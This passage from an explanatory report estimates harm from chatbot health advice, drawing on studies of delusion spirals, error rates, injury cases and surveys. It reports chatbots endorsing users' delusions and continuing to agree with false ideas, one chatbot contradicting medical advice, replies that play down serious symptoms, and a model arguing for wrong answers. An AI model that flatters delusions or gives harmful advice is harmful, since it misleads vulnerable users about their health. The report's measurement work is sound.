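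The chatbot's own earlier messages had the largest influence. On average, they roughly tripled the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion (an increase of 1.09 in the log-odds). For the user's next message, the chatbot's messages raised those odds by about half. A chatbot that has agreed with a false idea therefore tends to keep agreeing with it, which makes an early correction especially valuable.

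These figures show which messages tended to come before others, which doesn't prove that one caused the other. If a conversation turns to a secret discovery, the user and the chatbot may both keep endorsing it because it is still the subject. An experiment could separate the two explanations, but trying to induce delusions would be unethical. The figures also rely on a language model's labels, and about a third of the user messages it labelled delusional were not delusional according to most human raters.

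The sample came mainly from a support group for people who felt that chatbots had harmed them, so it can't show how common such spirals are. At least ten of the 19 people mostly used GPT-4o, and newer models may behave differently. The transcripts also can't show whether they would have developed similar beliefs in an online forum, where other members can also reinforce a delusion.

Such cases fit badly into the formula for H, which counts a conversation once no matter how many times the chatbot repeats a false statement. A five-minute chat and a month-long exchange about the same delusion would each add 1 to N, although the user could be far more likely to act on the delusion after the month-long exchange. An estimate that includes these harms would need to treat long conversations as a separate group, with their own values of s, a and h.

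## A worked estimate for health answers

Suppose a million people each have one conversation in which they ask a chatbot for advice. The calculation below estimates how many of them would act on harmful advice. It is an illustration, not a forecast, and it shows how the formula works and how much the result depends on its inputs.

A rate of harmful advice can come from the trial in which people discussed everyday problems with GPT-4o. Luettgau and colleagues estimated that 0.96% of the conversations would have contained potentially harmful advice without their filter. At that rate,

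1,000,000 × 0.0096 = 9,600

people would receive harmful advice. In the same trial, 75.6% of people with a personal problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice. If people follow harmful advice just as often, then

9,600 × 0.756 ≈ 7,260

of them act on it.

Someone who relied on research on misinformation would get a very different answer. In Loomba's experiment, false posts lowered the share of people who would definitely accept a vaccine by about 6 percentage points, and a conversion rate of 60% from intentions to behaviour roughly reproduces Allen's estimate for Facebook. If a harmful answer has the same effect as those posts, then the number who act is

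9,600 × 0.06 × 0.6 ≈ 350

Both calculations assume that the chatbot gives the same answers to the same people. Their results differ by a factor of about 20 because of the transfer assumption, the choice of which study's participants best represent people who receive a harmful answer. Other experiments described in earlier sections could also be used for this assumption.

| Harmful answers affect people as much as | Probability of acting | People who act |
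|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's everyday advice, by people's own account | 75.6% | 7,260 |
| A chatbot promoting the worse of two funds | 29.3% | 2,810 |
| Claude arguing for wrong quiz answers, if 60% of those persuaded act | 9% | 870 |
| Five false posts about vaccines, if 60% of lost intentions change behaviour | 3.6% | 350 |
| One false headline about vaccines, with the same 60% | 0.9% | 90 |

The last row is arguably a fairer comparison than the one above it, since Loomba's participants saw five posts but a user may receive only one harmful answer. Including it widens the range to a factor of about 80. Both vaccine figures are probably too low for someone who asked because they had a decision to make. The 75.6% figure is too high, because it includes people who would have done the same anyway. A result in the hundreds or low thousands seems more plausible than either extreme.

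### Problems with the inputs

The 0.96% comes from 22 conversations with a 2024 model, and many participants discussed careers, relationships or hobbies instead of health. They were members of the public rather than patients, and Luettgau and colleagues think that little of the advice was technical. The figure may therefore not apply to a person asking whether two heart medicines are safe together.

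The conversations also lasted 20 minutes, which gave GPT-4o many chances to give harmful advice. Such advice appeared in 0.09% of its replies, so a conversation with only three replies would have about a 0.27% chance of containing any. Using that figure would reduce every result in the table by more than two-thirds.

An answer can also be potentially harmful without being false, so the 9,600 people are not the number who received a consequential false statement, which is what *s* measures.

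The 75.6% covers all the personal topics. Among people who discussed health, 73.0% followed the advice, and using that rate would lower the first result only from 7,260 to about 7,010. A bigger problem is that the advice these people followed was mostly sound. They were more likely to follow advice that surprised them, so people might follow bad advice more often if it tends to be more surprising than good advice. But some bad advice is surprising because it is obviously wrong, and people may reject it.

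The 6-point figure comes from one subject, COVID-19 vaccines, and nobody measured how many of the lost intentions became missed vaccinations.

### Newer error rates

The best recent data on real health conversations come from *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026), for which 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan shared their ChatGPT histories. These included 15,555 health conversations between December 2022 and February 2026. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the safety of each reply from 1 (most dangerous) to 7, and each conversation received the score of its worst reply.

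Depending on the country, 20.6% to 26.3% of health conversations scored 3 or below, which Roy Chowdhury and Garimella call high-risk. The lowest score went to 4.4% to 6.0%. Questions about the user's own symptoms or illnesses were high-risk 33% to 48% of the time, compared with 8% to 12% for general health information. Trials in which healthy people discuss everyday problems may therefore miss the most dangerous conversations.

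These rates aren't values of *s* either. One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found incorrect or harmful advice in 48% of them. That category includes sound advice that lacked a necessary warning, so the share of conversations with a false statement may be lower. In 44%, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to a professional or played down how serious the situation was.

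The danger of advice can also depend on who receives it. Fasting is usually safe for a healthy adult but not for someone with an eating disorder. For users who had revealed something about their health in earlier conversations, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella gave Gemini that information and had it score the replies again. About a quarter of the conversations that had seemed safe were now scored as high-risk. The high-risk share rose most for conversations about fitness, by 26 to 30 percentage points.

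All these scores come from one model, Gemini. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which describes a system for rating medical answers, cites research by Nasser in which language models barely agreed with each other on absolute scores (0.042, where 1 is perfect agreement), although each model was consistent with itself. Gemini's scores may therefore be right in ranking symptom questions as riskier than general ones, but another model's scores might put the share of high-risk conversations far above or below a fifth.

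Another source of error rates is *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025), which tested AI systems on cases in which doctors had asked specialists for advice. It compared the systems' recommendations with specialists' ratings of thousands of possible actions. Depending on the system, following the recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as not ordering a vital test. If the same was true of the worst system, it recommended a severely harmful action in less than about 5% of cases. These cases were difficult enough for a doctor to want help, so the rate for ordinary questions should be lower.

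OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the share of health responses with at least one suspected factual error fell by 71% in the two months before June 2026, but it doesn't give the share itself. If the rate of harmful advice had fallen from 0.96% by the same proportion, it would now be about 0.28%. That is a guess, because a factual error is not the same as harmful advice and the trial used a much older model.

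| Share of conversations with harmful advice | People exposed, per million | Act, if 75.6% follow it | Act, if 3.6% follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28% (the trial's rate after a 71% fall) | 2,800 | 2,100 | 100 |
| 0.96% (the trial's rate) | 9,600 | 7,260 | 350 |
| 5% (roughly the share with Gemini's lowest score) | 50,000 | 37,800 | 1,800 |
| 21% (roughly the share with any high-risk score) | 210,000 | 158,800 | 7,560 |

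The largest result is more than a thousand times the smallest. The last row is the least suitable for this calculation, because it includes many milder problems and because people can't follow a missing warning the way they follow an instruction. The true rate for health questions may well be above 0.96%, since that figure includes so many conversations about other topics.

It is also unclear whether the rate is falling. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, the high-risk share rose with each major model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries. It then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria, though the data include few conversations with that model. The rise does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's figure, because OpenAI counted factual errors and its comparison covers a later period. A newer model could make fewer factual errors while giving more specific advice and refusing less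 often.

The scoring method may also explain part of the rise. Each conversation receives the score of its worst reply, so the high-risk share would rise if people had longer conversations with newer models, even if individual replies were just as safe as before.

### What people would have done anyway

The figure of 7,260 includes people who would have done something just as harmful after a web search. Nobody has measured how many, but research on self-triage (deciding how urgently you need care) gives a rough idea. According to *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople*, a review of such studies, people without medical training choose correctly 47% to 62% of the time, and so wrongly 38% to 53% of the time.

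If the same share of the 9,600 people would have acted as badly without the chatbot, the added probability of acting falls from 75.6% to between 23% and 38%. The number of people who act because of the chatbot then falls from 7,260 to between about 2,200 and 3,600.

This adjustment is crude. Some wrong decisions are merely overcautious, such as going to hospital with a cold, so subtracting all of them removes too many people. But questions that chatbots get wrong are probably harder than average, and people may be more likely to go wrong on them whatever source they use. The review's figures also describe people deciding without help, though a search may not help much. In Bean's trial, people who mostly used search engines also chose the wrong action more than half the time.

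The lower estimate of 350 doesn't need this adjustment, because Loomba's 6 points are already a difference between two groups.

Good answers could also outweigh the harm. In the first calculation, 990,400 people receive no harmful advice. The net effect would be zero if about 0.7% of their conversations each prevented an equally harmful action, for a total of 7,260. This isn't an unreasonable hope, since language models in the same review choose the right level of urgency 58% to 76% of the time, more often than laypeople. But people using the models in Bean's trial did no better than people using other sources.

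Wu and colleagues also calculated that if the doctor did nothing, this could have caused severe harm in 37% of cases, more than following even the worst AI system. A chatbot may therefore be worse than a doctor but still much better than nothing for a person who can't see one.

### From bad decisions to serious injuries

The least certain number is the share of these actions that cause serious injury. If it is 1 in 10, the 7,260 people in the first calculation would suffer about 730 serious injuries, and if it is 1 in 1,000, about 7. With the lower estimate of 350 people, the same two shares give 35 injuries and fewer than 1. No study of chatbots gives much reason to choose one of these figures over another.

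Researchers have measured how dangerous advice could be much more often than its actual effects on health. The specialists in Wu's study rated how much each action could harm a patient, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella note that they observed risk scores but not health outcomes.

Measuring the share directly would take a very large study. Suppose researchers followed 300 people who had acted on harmful advice, and none suffered a serious injury. By a standard statistical rule, the true rate could still be as high as 3/300, or 1%. If 0.73% of conversations lead someone to act on harmful advice, as in the first calculation, finding 300 such people would require about 41,000 conversations, or more than 800,000 at the lower rate.

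An average across all harmful advice would be of limited use anyway, because a few very dangerous actions probably cause most of the serious injuries, and a sample of ordinary conversations could easily include none of them. Doctors know enough to estimate *h* for particular actions, such as taking a large overdose of paracetamol or staying at home with diabetic ketoacidosis, but nobody knows how often chatbot users take each one.

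The chance of injury also depends on whether someone catches the mistake in time. About 42% of Americans who used AI for advice about their physical health never followed up with a doctor or other professional, according to Fierce Healthcare's *3 in 10 adults turn to AI or social media*. Many presumably had minor problems that didn't need a doctor. Most of the others spoke to someone who might have noticed an error, though perhaps only after they had acted on it.

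### How many people ask

Asking chatbots about health is now common. In a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults in June 2026, 34% had used chatbots for at least one of eight health-related reasons (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter had used them to work out what was causing symptoms, 22% to learn about treatments and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor.

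The last group is especially important for estimating harm, because a wrong answer can directly delay treatment. But the survey measured whether people ever do this, not how often. An earlier Pew survey, which Healthcare Dive summarises, found that just over 20% of Americans used chatbots for health information at least sometimes and only 7% did so often. In a poll by the health research organisation KFF (2026), 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. These surveys agree fairly well on how many people ask, but they don't measure *N*, the number of conversations.

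OpenAI has better data on use but publishes only broad figures. Its *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026) says that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. In June, the company gave figures of more than 230 million people and "billions of messages a week". It had already used the 230 million figure earlier in the year, so part of the apparent jump is probably due to the June figure being out of date.

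Those totals include much that isn't medical advice. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), people send nearly 2 million messages a week about health insurance, where a mistake is more likely to cost money than to cause an injury. Other people ask for recipes or help preparing for an appointment. In Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data, questions about symptoms and existing illnesses made up about a third of health conversations.

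Multiplying 300 million people by one of the rates above would not give a reliable weekly number of victims. The rates differ by a factor of more than a thousand, even before accounting for injuries, and they apply to conversations, not to people or messages. Still, at this scale, even a very low rate of injury would matter.

### Recorded cases

Recorded injuries are one way to check an estimate. The bromide case is among the best documented, although the doctors never saw the conversation with the chatbot. They published it in August 2025 as *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*. It is also in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI.

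The case shows how easily such injuries go unrecorded. When the man arrived at the hospital, he said he took no medicines or supplements. He explained the bromide and ChatGPT's part in his experiment only after treatment had begun to work. If he had not mentioned the chatbot, the doctors could have diagnosed the same poisoning without knowing that AI was involved. If he had recovered at home, probably nobody would have recorded the poisoning.

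Bromide poisoning also happens without chatbots. The doctors mention recent cases involving dietary supplements, sedatives and too much of a cough medicine. This man already had an extremely restrictive diet and several vitamin deficiencies, so he might have harmed himself with another dietary experiment. One case can't show whether chatbots have made bromide poisoning more common. To find out, researchers would need to compare the number of poisonings before and after people began using chatbots, and allow for how easily people can now buy bromide online.

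After the report appeared, OpenAI referred Live Science to its terms of use, under which people should not treat ChatGPT's output as their only source of factual information or as a substitute for professional advice. In October 2026, Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots, and none repeated the mistake (*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*). Illingworth thinks the main problem now is what chatbots leave out. The test was small and the question had become famous, so the result is weak evidence about equally dangerous mistakes that nobody has publicised. But it suggests that a count of old cases can exaggerate the danger from current models.

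Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a more recent case of a man in his thirties whose chatbot appeared to reinforce his delusions and contradict medical advice. Their report includes excerpts from the chats, which let them say more about the chatbot's role than the doctors in the bromide case could, but they attribute the episode itself to drug use. The chatbot may have made it worse or longer, but nobody can know how he would have fared without it.

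Incident databases share these weaknesses, and they also depend on someone noticing a case and submitting it. The number of entries can rise because chatbots cause more harm, because more people use them, or because journalists have become more interested. Strange cases also tend to attract more attention. A man who poisons himself with an obsolete sedative is more likely to make the news than a woman who waits two extra days to have an infection treated, although delays like hers may well do more harm in total.

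Most importantly, case counts lack a denominator. Suppose a database lists 20 serious injuries from chatbots' health advice. If those are all the injuries from 20 million conversations, the rate is one in a million. If they are 1% of the injuries from 20 billion conversations, the rate is one in 10 million. A database doesn't include the number of conversations or the share of injuries that people report, so its total is compatible with a very wide range of injury rates.

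### Surveys of people who say they were harmed

Surveys do have a denominator, because they include people who weren't harmed. In July 2026, the polling company Opinium surveyed 2,000 British adults for Uswitch, a price-comparison service. It asked the 837 who had turned to AI for advice whether a chatbot had ever given them advice that "turned out to be wrong and caused a real problem". Of these, 23% said yes, 64% said no and 13% weren't sure. Uswitch extrapolated this result to more than 5 million people in Britain.

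Among those who said yes, 30% reported embarrassment or upset, 25% a financial loss, 24% a health scare and 21% a damaged relationship. About 5.5% of the people who had asked for advice, or 46 of the 837, therefore reported a health scare.

That is loosely comparable to the first calculation. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's participants averaged about 12 health conversations each. If 0.73% of conversations lead someone to act on harmful advice, the chance of at least one such conversation in 12 is about 8%. With the weaker effect of false posts, the chance is about 0.4%. The survey's 5.5% is much closer to 8%.

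The match may well be a coincidence. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone that a mole looks cancerous, they have had a health scare even if they do nothing about it. The participants also came from different countries, and British users may have more or fewer conversations. The comparison is only weak evidence against the lowest estimates.

There are other reasons to doubt the 23%. It is entirely self-reported, and few respondents could prove that the advice was wrong or that it caused the problem. People who remember a bad experience vividly may blame the chatbot for a decision they had already made. Others may have answered no because they never discovered that the advice was bad. Uswitch also used this striking result to promote its service, though it published the wording of its questions and the number of respondents.

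Self-reports also don't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Someone who lost money on a chatbot's tip might have lost just as much on a friend's. Uswitch didn't report how many people had a similar problem after a web search, or how often a chatbot's advice had prevented a problem. If 23% of chatbot users and 23% of search users reported a problem, chatbots might be adding no harm.

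A Canadian survey has a comparison group, but it is the wrong one. People who followed AI's health advice were five times as likely to report a bad effect on their health as a result, according to CP24's *Doctors warn against dangers of health misinformation from AI sources* (2026). They were presumably compared with people who hadn't followed it, who could hardly have a bad reaction to advice they ignored. Followers would therefore report more harm even if the advice were excellent, as would people who follow their doctor's advice. Sicker people may also be more likely to follow advice and to get worse.

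McGill University's *Expert* (2026) cites a Canadian Medical Association survey in which 97% of doctors had intervened to prevent or deal with harm after a patient followed false health information from the internet, including advice from AI. The survey had 645 respondents, according to CP24's *False online health information prompts doctors to intervene, survey finds* (2026). The 97% figure doesn't show how many patients were affected, because a doctor who had seen one such patient would presumably count the same as a doctor who saw one every day. It also doesn't show how much of the problem comes from chatbots rather than websites and social media.

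Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compare this situation with medicines, which regulators keep monitoring after approval. They suggest that donated chat histories could be used to monitor chatbots in a similar way. The histories show what the chatbot wrote and how many conversations took place, a number that incident databases lack. If donors also shared their medical records, researchers could begin to count injuries, though they would need far more than 1,252 people and a similar group who used search engines instead.
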